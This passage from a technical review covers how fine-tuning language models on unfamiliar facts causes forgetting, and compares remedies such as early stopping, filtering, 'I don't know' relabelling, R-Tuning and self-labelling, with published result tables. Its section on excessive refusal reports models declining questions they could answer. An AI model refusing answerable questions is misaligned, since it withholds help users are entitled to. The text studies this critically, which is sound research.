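A shortage of capacity can't explain this, because the model stored a million extra facts with little forgetting. To check that the degree of similarity mattered, Kaplan and colleagues also replaced one or two tokens in each realistic name with random ones. Before training, they measured how close the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities, using cosine similarity (where 1 means that two vectors point the same way). They then taught the model 10,000 facts about each kind of name.

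| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is strong evidence for interference. It also rules out the simplest guessing account, in which any training on unknown answers makes a model more likely to guess on every question, but two other versions of that account remain possible.

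One possible explanation, which would produce the same table, is that the model learns to answer differently depending on how the question looks. It can tell "Loc_fcfb46ee" from a real town more easily than it can "Bergadena", so it could learn to make up countries for codes and still recall them for towns.

The other concerns questions the model can't answer. Gao, Schulman and Goldberg worried mainly that a model would make something up when it ought to admit ignorance. The invented-places experiment measured accuracy on facts the model had known, so it doesn't show whether the model became more likely to invent answers elsewhere. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, which found that when a fine-tuned model was asked a question it couldn't answer, its response mimicked those attached to the unknown examples in its training data. Interference therefore looks like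 the main cause of lost knowledge, but learned guessing may still explain how models respond to questions they can't answer.

Gekhman and colleagues read the spread to new relations as a sign of guessing, but it is about as consistent with interference. Dang and colleagues trained models on reasoning questions about unknown people, then tested four variants of each question on people the models knew. If the original question asked whether someone's birth year is odd, one variant asked in almost the same words whether it is even, and another asked whether it is odd in completely different words. Accuracy fell by 16.6 per cent on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 per cent on questions with the same meaning but different wording.

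*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a related kind of spillover, called priming. After a model learns a new text, it starts to use the text's content in unrelated contexts. Across 1,320 test texts, the probability the model gave to each text's key words before training predicted how strong the priming would be.

### How a new fact disturbs an old one

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the model's store of facts as a single matrix W. The network turns the name of each subject x into a vector k_x, called its key, and each possible answer y has an output vector u_y. The score of answer y for subject x is

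$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose we now fine-tune on a new subject j with the label a. Differentiating the NLL shows that one training step changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar{u})\,k_j^\top$$

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives the answers. Putting this change into the score of an old subject h gives

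$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\; u_y^\top (u_a - \bar{u})\;\, k_j^\top k_h$$

The last factor, the product of the two keys, measures the overlap between the new subject and the old one. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan, because the two names have similar keys. Once Greece scores higher than Italy for Milan, the model has forgotten where Milan is. Teaching it that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece pushes just as strongly towards Greece, but barely changes the scores for Milan if the two keys have little in common.

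Over many new facts these disturbances partly cancel, and what remains depends on S_h, the sum of the squared overlaps with the old subject. The chance of forgetting is then roughly

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right)$$

where m_h is the lead of the correct answer over its nearest rival before fine-tuning, d is the length of the key vectors, and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting becomes likelier with more new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a bigger lead. This would explain why MaybeKnown facts suffer more than HighlyKnown ones, if their lead is smaller to begin with.

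The derivation holds the keys fixed during training and assumes that no two new facts have the same answer, which is false when a million places share a list of countries. Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, but it gets even that wrong with the similarities from the table above. A million random identifiers at 0.45 give a sum of squares of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places at 0.71 give about 7,000 at most. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a fall of about 4 points, compared with about 10 for the name-like places. Perhaps much of the measured similarity is common to everything the model reads and plays no part in recall. This result doesn't rule out overlap as a cause of forgetting, but it shows that the raw cosine is not a reliable way to predict how much forgetting will occur.

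The changes in the model's internal representations were consistent with interference. In the middle layer, the representations of real places drifted by about 5 per cent in the first epoch, whichever names were in the training data. The drift stopped there with random identifiers but continued to about 11 per cent with 10,000 name-like places.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that new facts corrupted stored ones in a small model (44 million parameters) they had trained from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred updates, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final drop in performance but didn't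 prevent the initial collapse.

Fine-tuning on people the model had already encountered caused no such collapse, so reinforcing facts a model knows weakly is evidently much safer than teaching it new ones. In one run, the model had seen 120,000 of the people only rarely in pretraining and got about half of their details right. Further training on them raised this to nearly 70 per cent.

Zucchet and colleagues looked for the damage in two parts of the network. Attention layers move information between tokens, for example from a person's name to where the model must produce a birth year. Feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to hold many of the stored facts. Attention patterns changed little during fine-tuning. A toy network with one feed-forward layer and no attention, trained to match 8,192 random keys to values, showed the same collapse when it had to learn new pairs,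 so corrupted feed-forward memories are enough to produce the effect.

Dang and colleagues blame attention instead. In their models, training on unknown people weakened attention to the name in the question, and accuracy fell along with it. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different baselines. Zucchet and colleagues compared attention before and after fine-tuning, while Dang and colleagues compared it with attention in a model fine-tuned on known people. Fine-tuning on known people strengthens attention to names, so the decline that Dang and colleagues report may partly be the absence of that gain.

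Adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to its original state greatly reduced the errors on the affected attribute and on real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to names fell even further than without the penalty, so weak attention to names can't fully explain the errors.

### Erased, or only out of reach

A model that just has trouble recalling its old facts is easier to repair than one that has lost them, and several results suggest that the problem is recall. In the odd-and-even experiment, asking about the same birth year in different words avoided most of the damage, which would be impossible if training had erased the birth year. Dang and colleagues also found that adding known facts at the very end of training, making up 20 per cent of the data, brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Much of this recovery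 extended to attributes that the added facts did not cover.

*From Parameters to Prompts* (Gong, Huang and Liang, 2025) compares models fine-tuned only on known facts with models fine-tuned only on unknown ones. When training of Llama-3.1-8B was stopped early, accuracy was 40.3 per cent after known facts and 28.3 per cent after unknown ones. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised these to 43.5 and 41.6 per cent, shrinking the gap from 12 points to 2, so most of the missing answers were still in the model. Testing only with questions that lack such examples therefore overstates how much knowledge the model has lost, although users mostly do ask questions that way.

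The gap between the two Llama models also narrowed on less similar tests. It was only about 1 point on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. That result fits the interference account, but models have to pick an answer on a multiple-choice test, so their scores would hardly show whether one had become more willing to guess.

### Stopping early

Early stopping means ending training when accuracy on held-out questions is highest, or going back to a copy of the model saved at that point. It is the simplest remedy because it changes neither the data nor the loss. It works because the model learns the format and the known facts long before it learns most of the unknown ones. For PaLM 2-S, the Unknown examples were almost harmless at the best stopping point, and removing them before training made little difference.

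Early stopping ends training before the model has learned the Unknown examples, so it does not help when the purpose of fine-tuning is to teach new facts. (Later sections cover ways to teach new facts with less forgetting.) Early stopping can also fail when the purpose is only to teach a format or a style.

- **No known facts of a given type.** In the experiments with invented people, one epoch on a wholly unknown attribute did about as much damage as 20. Collapse can also come within a few hundred updates, as it did in the 44-million-parameter model, leaving no good moment to stop.
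- **Several tasks at once.** Gekhman and colleagues warn that each task in a mixed dataset may have its own best stopping point. Their held-out questions covered only the trained relations, so the best epoch for those need not have been the best for the seven others.
- **The wrong measure.** A curve that tracks how well the model follows instructions can keep rising while its factual knowledge falls.

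Kaplan and colleagues saw the last problem on realistic data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. Accuracy on facts the model had known was 82.1 per cent at the start, peaked at 86.9 per cent after the third epoch, and dropped to 80.3 per cent after the fourth. The instruction-following score was best after the fourth epoch, so choosing a checkpoint by that score alone would have lost 6.6 points of factual accuracy compared with the third.

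*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared two common ways of choosing when to stop training, validation accuracy and validation perplexity (the exponential of the average NLL per token, so lower is better). Using perplexity tended to give an earlier stopping point, because perplexity began to rise while accuracy was still improving. The paper recommends taking the most accurate saved model whose perplexity lies within a chosen range. That compromise suits reasoning tasks, but neither measure tests whether the model still recalls facts that the validation questions don't cover.

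### Which curves to watch

Five curves show most of what can go wrong. Plotting them requires knowledge labels for the training examples, from SliCK or a test that needs less compute, and a set of held-out questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

| Accuracy or score on | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Known training examples | When this flattens, the model has learned the format |
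| Unknown training examples | A rise here usually accompanies forgetting |
| Held-out known questions of the trained types | The peak is the default place to stop |
| Held-out known questions of other types | An earlier peak means that the damage is spreading |
| The task that fine-tuning is meant to improve | Any gain after the factual peak has to justify the facts lost |

The held-out questions should include some MaybeKnown ones, because accuracy on those falls further and so gives a clearer signal. The held-out set should also be large. The Alpaca test used 229 questions, which makes the sampling error on each accuracy figure about 2 points. With 1,000 questions, it would be about 1 point.

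Testing the model once per epoch may be too infrequent. One epoch in the 8,000-plus-8,000 experiment was about 1,000 updates, several times as many as the 44-million-parameter model took to collapse. Saving and testing the model every hundred updates or so at the beginning would catch a collapse that fast.

A rising curve can also hide forgetting, because a base model gets better at answering questions with no examples in the prompt simply by learning the format. Asking the held-out questions with solved examples in the prompt, before and during fine-tuning, removes most of the gain from format. A short run on the known examples alone shows how high the curve would go without the Unknown ones.

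## Removing the examples or relabelling them "I don't know"

Early stopping leaves Unknown examples in the training set and relies on the model learning them last. Filtering removes them before training. Relabelling keeps the question but changes its answer to "I don't know", so the model never has to learn the fact.

### Filtering, step by step

1. Run a knowledge test such as SliCK on every training example, using the exact base model that will go through fine-tuning.
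2. Look up the correct answers for at least a sample of the flagged examples, since some of the labels may be false.
3. Count how many examples of each question type would remain. If a type would disappear, add some facts of that type that the model knows.
4. Remove the Unknown examples and keep the others, including those the model gets right only some of the time.
5. Train on what remains, and compare the result with a run on the unfiltered data that stops at its best point.

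Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each of their PaLM 2-S mixtures without replacing them, so a mixture that was 25 per cent Unknown shrank by a quarter. At the best stopping point, removing these examples barely changed accuracy. After 50 epochs, the models trained on filtered mixtures were more accurate than those trained on the full mixtures, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples removed. The accuracy of the models trained on filtered mixtures hardly fell between the best stopping point and the end of training.

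Even with early stopping, accuracy was lower in mixtures with more Unknown examples. Removing those examples didn't raise it, so the likely cause is that these mixtures contained fewer Known examples. Adding Known examples would probably help such a dataset more than removing Unknown ones.

Filtering also takes far more compute than early stopping because of the knowledge test, so it makes most sense when no single stopping point suits the whole run.

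### Why the best-known examples are not enough

If Unknown examples do harm, keeping only the facts the model knows best might help. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by training on one SliCK category at a time, with the same number of examples in each run. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training examples | All questions, best stopping point | MaybeKnown questions, best stopping point | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
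|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 60.1 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 69.9 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 59.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 52.9 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 67.6 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

Training on MaybeKnown facts beat training on HighlyKnown ones by 3.1 points at the best stopping point. About 2.3 of those points came from MaybeKnown questions, which made up about 23 per cent of the question set and had a gain of 9.8 points. A model trained only on facts it always recalls apparently gets too little practice at retrieving those it recalls only under some prompts.

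The natural mix did as well as MaybeKnown facts alone when training stopped early, so a dataset doesn't need to be cut down to that category. It is less clear whether to remove WeaklyKnown facts. Training on them alone for 50 epochs lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown questions to 73.5 per cent, so a filter that removes only Unknown examples can leave some harmful ones behind. The experiment doesn't show how much harm WeaklyKnown facts do when mixed with better-known ones.

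Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the best-known facts make the best training data. In their most controlled test, they took questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and split them by the popularity of the subject. One half was about popular subjects like Chrysler, and the other was about obscure ones like the actor Edwin Wallock. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on each half and tested it on questions with other answers. Accuracy was 44.5 per cent after training on the popular half and 37.4 per cent after training on the obscure half.

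The gap was widest on less popular test questions and almost absent on the most popular fifth, so a match between the training data and the test questions can't explain it. On MMLU history questions, with the model's own loss used as a proxy for popularity, accuracy was 61.4 per cent after training on the most familiar questions, 58.8 per cent after training on all of them and 55.6 per cent after training on the least familiar.

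Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a one-layer transformer that can draw its answer either from the subject s or from the wording of the question p. Training changes the matrix W that controls attention in proportion to

$$(s_{rel} - p_{rel})\,\big(\phi(s) - \phi(p)\big)\,\phi(p)^\top$$

where φ turns a token into a vector, and s_rel and p_rel measure how much the subject and the wording each help to predict the label. If the model has stored the fact weakly, "occupation" may be a better clue to "actor" than the person's name is. The bracket is then negative and attention moves from the name to the wording. Since the same wording occurs in every question about occupations, the model becomes more likely to guess for everyone, including people whose jobs it knows.

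Training on a well-known fact shifts the model's attention back towards the subject's name. This may be why training on a random half of the data, which includes some popular subjects, worked only slightly worse than training on the popular half. In the real Llama model, attention to the subject was indeed lower after training on obscure facts.

These results mostly agree with those of Gekhman and colleagues once we account for how much data each filter keeps. HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown facts made up 47 per cent of their question set, so the better-known half would contain nearly all of both. Popularity is only a rough proxy for what a model knows, and on the history questions, training on just the top 30 per cent worked better than training on the full set. But neither study's results are a reason to discard facts that the model recalls some of the time.

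### What Meta did with Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its open models, cites Gekhman and colleagues for the principle that fine-tuning should teach a model to "know what it knows" and not add knowledge. Meta did this by generating new training data rather than filtering an existing set. It took a passage from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write a factual question about it, and sampled several answers from Llama 3 without showing it the passage. Llama 3 then judged each answer for correctness against the passage, and separately for informativeness. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal as the label.

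This procedure combines matching the data to the model with relabelling. It also starts from text the model has seen, so a refusal can be the label for a fact the model has stored but can't recall. The report's section on factuality contains no measurement of how much the procedure helped.

### What filtering throws away

Removing every Unknown example would have shrunk Gekhman and colleagues' question set by more than a third. It also removes any new facts in those examples, which defeats the purpose if fine-tuning was meant to teach them.

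The removed examples will also be disproportionately about rare subjects. Removing them won't necessarily make the model worse at recalling the obscure facts it already knows, since Ghosal and colleagues found that training on popular subjects helped most on less popular questions. But the model still won't know the facts it lacked about rare subjects.

Filtering also preserves the model's mistakes. If a model always gives Belmopan as the capital of Toledo District, removing the example with the correct answer leaves it just as confident in the wrong one.

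Removing whole examples is especially wasteful when answers are long. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in a general instruction set into single claims and tested Qwen3-4B-Base on each one. They classed 79.4 per cent of the claims that required knowledge as known. If claims were independent, an answer with ten such claims would have only a 10 per cent chance of containing no unknown ones. Unknown claims probably cluster in certain answers, which would raise that figure, but a filter that kept only fully known answers would still discard a lot of usable text.

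Becker and colleagues removed only the unknown claims. For each claim, GPT-5-mini wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. A claim counted as known if the model gave a supporting answer to at least two questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained. They compared this method with UNIT_cut, an earlier one that drops claims to which the model gives a low probability. They asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

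| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) | Share supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0 |
| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1 |
| Claims the model can't recall removed | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2 |

UNIT_cut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and hardly any supported ones. The stricter method removed nearly four fifths of the unsupported claims, but it also halved the number of supported ones and made the model refuse to write half of the biographies. UNIT_cut may be the better choice for a team that needs long, informative answers.

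### "I don't know" as the label

A removed example can't teach the model when to abstain, which Gekhman and colleagues name as a possible drawback of filtering. In a test on the mixture that was half Unknown, they instead replaced the label of every Unknown example with "I don't know" and left the Known half unchanged.

At the best stopping point, the model trained on the relabelled data answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. The model trained on the original labels answered every question and got 43.0 per cent right. Because these accuracies have different denominators, right and wrong answers are better compared as shares of all questions. The relabelled model answered about 36 per cent of all questions correctly (0.587 × 0.618).

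| Labels of the Unknown half | Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Best stopping point | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| True answers | 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

The model trained on relabelled data answered fewer questions but was more reliable. Its right answers fell by 6.7 points and its wrong answers by 34.6, a ratio of about one to five. If a right answer scores 1 and an abstention 0, relabelling gives a higher total score when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.2.

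The model was right on 61.8 per cent of the questions it answered. This would have been 43 per cent if it had declined questions at random, and 73 per cent if it had declined only questions that the ordinary model got wrong. It therefore chose which questions to decline fairly well, but far from perfectly.

Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the new labels reduce the damage from long training, since accuracy on answered questions was still 61.8 per cent after 50 epochs. However, the share of all questions answered correctly still fell by about 2 points, roughly half the fall with the original labels.

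### Why the position of the labels matters

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of why a few thousand "I don't know" labels affect questions the model has never seen. During fine-tuning, a model can't easily link an unfamiliar question to its label. It can still lower its loss by learning which labels unfamiliar questions tend to have. The best such blind guess is

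$$P_{unf} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} -\log P(s_i)$$

where U is the set of unfamiliar examples and s_i is the label of example i. The solution is simply the frequency of each label in U. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this distribution whenever a test question was unfamiliar.

They tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B separately on two sets of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first set, the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D. The second set had the same familiar questions, but half of the unfamiliar ones were labelled B and the other half C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

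In a further experiment on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, Kang and colleagues labelled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know" in one training set, and the same number of randomly chosen examples in another. The model with targeted labels abstained more as questions became less familiar, while the model with random labels abstained at about the same rate however familiar the question was. To teach a model when to abstain, the labels therefore have to be on questions that this particular model can't answer.

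A result from Becker and colleagues fits the same explanation. They trained three models on data with the same 302 refusals and 1,777 other answers, in which the claims were all known to the model, half known or all unknown. The models refused to write 214, 13 and 4 of the 500 biographies, respectively. When the ordinary answers contained only known claims, refusals were presumably the main response the model saw to unfamiliar material. When half the claims were unknown, the model also learned to write about things it didn't know.

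Those runs also suggest that partial cleaning may achieve little. The share of supported claims in the biographies was 39.1 per cent with all claims unknown, 39.5 per cent with half unknown and 51.8 per cent with none unknown. The runs used only one model and one dataset, and the number of claims per answer varied somewhat between them.

Long answers are harder to relabel because a blanket "I don't know" would discard the parts the model knows. Kang and colleagues point out that the ideal label omits only the unfamiliar details, which makes it laborious to write. Becker and colleagues avoid this work by rewriting answers automatically, but their method needs a strong second model and many test questions per answer.

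### R-Tuning

The best-known relabelling method, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), predates both of these studies. It has the base model answer each training question once and compares the answer with the label. If the two match, it adds "I am sure" after the label, and if not, "I am unsure". The model learns to give an answer first and then say whether it is sure.

The original version of R-Tuning keeps the true label, so the model still trains on facts it doesn't know, and the method doesn't protect its old knowledge from interference. Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant that replaces the label with a refusal, and later papers, including *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), often use the name R-Tuning for that variant.

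They scored the original version by ranking answers by the model's confidence and averaging the precision at every cut-off, so the score is higher when right answers rank above wrong ones. With LLaMA-13B, R-Tuning raised the score from 51.9 to 68.9 on MMLU subjects included in training and from 67.4 to 77.4 on other subjects. But with LLaMA-7B on new kinds of question in ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the score fell from 78.1 to 74.6.

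A variant decides which examples are uncertain without using their labels. It samples ten answers to each question, computes their entropy and marks the half of the examples with the highest entropy "unsure". It usually scored higher than the standard version, and generally higher than sampling ten answers from an ordinary fine-tuned model at test time and trusting the most consistent ones. The two versions differ when the model consistently believes something that contradicts the label. If the model always answers "Belmopan" and the label is "Punta Gorda", the standard version adds "I am unsure" to the label, while the entropy version will probably add "I am sure", even though the model never gave that answer.

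When a model confidently believes a wrong answer, relabelling the example "I don't know" may turn the error into an abstention. That is an improvement, but the model doesn't learn the right answer. If the original label was wrong and the model was right, relabelling trains the model to say "I don't know" to a question it could already answer correctly.

After R-Tuning, models also refused 87 to 99 per cent of questions that had no answer, such as those about invented concepts, compared with 1 to 35 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. These tests contained only unanswerable questions, though, so a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. Refusal also transfers better to some types of question than to others. When *TIAR* (2026) applied R-Tuning to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model abstained on 95.7 per cent of questions whose answers nobody knows, but on only 45.6 per cent of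 those with a false premise.

### Excessive refusal

The opposite failure is over-refusal, in which a model declines questions it could have answered. Over-refusal doesn't show up in accuracy on answered questions, which may even improve. Researchers can measure it by counting the held-out questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning but now declines.

After training with Becker and colleagues' strict filter, the model refused 79 per cent of the unanswerable questions in RefuNQ, which are made by swapping in invented nouns, compared with 51 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The published precision and recall imply that refusals of answerable questions also rose, from about 24 to 47 per cent. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, which have no factual answer.

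*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces over-refusal to two conflicts in the relabelled data. First, very similar questions can get opposite labels because the model answered one correctly and not the other. Second, the model's knowledge changes during fine-tuning, so a label of "I don't know" can become false. The paper's method, CRaFT, chooses labels using the model's certainty as well as its correctness, and uses a rehearsal training run to identify which facts the model is about to learn.

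Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, use gradients instead. Their method keeps the "I don't know" examples whose gradients best match the average for unknown questions, then gives each a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot(\bar{g}_{unknown} - \bar{g}_{known})}{\tau}\right)$$

Here g(x) is the example's gradient, the two averages are the mean gradients from teaching the model to answer "I don't know" to unknown and known questions, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. An example gets a larger weight if it teaches the model to decline unknown questions without also teaching it to decline known ones.

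Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They trained on MMLU for the MMLU test and on TriviaQA for the Natural Questions test. "Prompt only" means they told the original model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer.

| Method | MMLU right (%) | MMLU wrong (%) | MMLU declined (%) | Natural Questions right (%) | Natural Questions wrong (%) | Natural Questions declined (%) |
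|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 0 |
| Prompt only | 50.0 | 17.0 | 33 | 31.1 | 38.6 | 30 |
| R-Tuning | 63.9 | 21.6 | 15 | 25.1 | 74.9 | 0 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37 | 27.0 | 57.6 | 15 |
| GRAIT | 50.4 | 6.9 | 43 | 21.9 | 38.8 | 39 |

On MMLU, GRAIT beat the prompt, with the same share of right answers and less than half as many wrong ones. It did worse than the prompt on Natural Questions, with about the same share of wrong answers and 9 points fewer right ones. R-Tuning never declined to answer on Natural Questions. Before using abstention training, it is therefore worth running the prompt as a baseline on questions unlike the training data.

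How often a model trained with GRAIT declined to answer depended heavily on which known examples were selected. With the best-known examples in training, the model declined 43 per cent of MMLU questions and answered 6.9 per cent wrongly. With randomly chosen known examples, it declined 18 per cent and answered 20.5 per cent wrongly, and with the least securely known ones, it declined 11 per cent and answered 25.3 per cent wrongly. A model trained to answer only easy questions may learn to say "I don't know" to everything else. Removing the gradient-based weights, by contrast, changed the shares of right and wrong answers by less than a percentage point. Zhu and colleagues conclude that over-refusal can be reduced but not eliminated, because the examples that best taught the model to refuse unknown questions also tended to teach it to refuse known ones (a correlation of 0.886).

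*DeclineCraft* (2026) reports similar results for Trust-Align, a family of models tuned to abstain when retrieved documents don't contain the answer. The 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions attempted only about 43 per cent of the answerable questions, while every other configuration attempted at least 78.7 per cent. Other models averaged 65.7 per cent accuracy on the questions that the 3-billion-parameter version declined and 68.5 per cent on all answerable questions, so the declined questions were only slightly harder than average. The low attempt rate is partly due to a mismatch with the benchmark, which also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge.

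One response is to choose the labels more carefully. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), for example, builds its training set from the model's internal beliefs, to limit both over-refusal and invented answers. Another is reinforcement learning, which scores the answers a model produces instead of giving it fixed labels. If a right answer earns r, a wrong one costs c and an abstention earns a, answering pays when the probability p of being right satisfies

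$$p > \frac{a + c}{r + c}$$

Kang and colleagues used r = 2, c = 3 and a = 0, so their model should answer when it has more than a 60 per cent chance of being right. Lowering a to −1 would lower the threshold to 40 per cent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Rewards make this trade-off easier to adjust than fixed labels do, but they don't remove it.

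Learned abstention can also depend on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. Without that instruction in the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. Tests should therefore use the prompts that users will send.

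The order of training matters if the model must also learn to refuse harmful requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that teaching safety refusals before "I don't know" substantially reduced general ability and correct answers, while the reverse order preserved both. Further fine-tuning can also weaken abstention, according to earlier work cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), so the model needs retesting on the held-out questions after every later stage of training.

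## Replacing the answers with the model's own

Relabelling an example "I don't know" avoids training the model on a fact that contradicts what it believes, but it also trains the model not to answer. Self-labelling replaces the label with the model's own prediction, which trains the model to answer without contradicting its beliefs. However, the prediction may be false.

1. Ask the base model each training question, with a few solved questions in the prompt so that it answers in the right format.
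2. Decide which labels to replace. This can be all of them, only those that conflict with the model, or only those where the model's answer has passed some check.
3. Put the model's answer in place of the label. If the label includes an explanation, have the model write a new one, since the old explanation would argue for the old answer.
4. Fine-tune on the new labels with the ordinary loss.

When a label and a model disagree, the label is usually more likely to be right. Suppose that 95 per cent of the labels are right, the model is right on 80 per cent of the questions, and the two make mistakes independently. The label is right and the model wrong on 19 per cent of questions, and the reverse is true on 4 per cent. Replacing every conflicting label would spoil almost five labels for each one it fixed. So self-labelling has to be justified by its effect on other questions, except when the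 labels are less reliable than the model, which a later section covers.

It also matters how we draw the model's answer. Suppose the model gives Belmopan a probability of 0.6, Punta Gorda 0.3 and other towns 0.1. If the label is always the most probable answer, training pushes Belmopan's logit up by 0.4 and Punta Gorda's down by 0.3, so the model becomes surer of its mistake and less likely to produce the right answer. If we instead draw the label at random from the model's own probabilities, Belmopan gets a push of 0.4 upwards in 60 per cent of draws and 0.6 downwards in the other 40 per cent, which averages zero. Sumit and colleagues give the general form:

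$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so the sum has no gradient.

### False answers the model believed, against true ones it didn't

Ren and colleagues ran the most direct test of self-labelling. They took multiple-choice questions on medicine from the MedMCQA dataset, and on history, engineering and jurisprudence from the Xiezhi benchmark. Their base models were LLaMA-2 7B, 13B and 70B, and Mistral-7B. For each of the 16 model-subject pairs, they sorted the questions with their five-example probe, then built three training sets of equal size.

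- The harmonious set had questions the model answered correctly, with their true labels.
- The incompatible set had questions the model got wrong, also with their true labels.
- The self-aligning set had the same questions as the incompatible set, but the labels were the model's own wrong answers.

Every label in the self-aligning set was therefore false. The sets ranged from 534 to 2,518 questions, and each label came with an explanation. Ren and colleagues mixed in an equal proportion of general instructions, then trained for three epochs. They used the three kinds of test described in the first section, taking the same-subject and other-subject questions from MMLU. The figures below are percentage accuracies, averaged over the 16 pairings.

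| Training set | Same dataset | Same subject | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonious | 49.1 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Incompatible (true labels) | 37.8 | 41.4 | 41.9 |
| Self-aligning (false labels) | 43.1 | 51.2 | 48.8 |

Training on the false labels beat training on the true ones by 5.25, 9.78 and 6.97 points. The harmonious set did best of all, 10 to 15 points ahead of the incompatible one. (The paper's text gives its lead on other subjects as 14.57 points, but the individual results average 10.24.)

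The probe's 0.5 confidence cut-off makes these questions closer to contrary beliefs than the Unknown examples in most other experiments, so the result is unusually relevant to data that actually contradicts what a model believes.

In three of the 48 comparisons, the model scored higher when trained on the true labels than on self-labels. With self-labels, LLaMA-2-7B scored 4.8 points lower on the same-subject test after training on engineering, and 0.8 points lower on the same-dataset test after training on jurisprudence. LLaMA-2-13B scored 1.6 points lower with self-labels on the same-dataset test after training on medicine. All three differences could be due to chance, since the jurisprudence gap is two questions out of 250. The benefit also varied a lot between models. Self-labels raised LLaMA-2-7B's scores by only 3 to 4 points on average, compared with 8 to 15 for LLaMA-2-13B.

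Ren and colleagues didn't report accuracy on the training questions themselves. A self-labelled model would presumably go on getting those wrong.

### Did the true labels teach the model to distrust itself?

The model's first choice is wrong on every question in the incompatible set, which is not the case with ordinary fine-tuning data. A model can therefore lower its loss on this set without learning any facts, just by learning to reject whatever it would have answered. That habit would lower its score on every multiple-choice test, whatever the subject.

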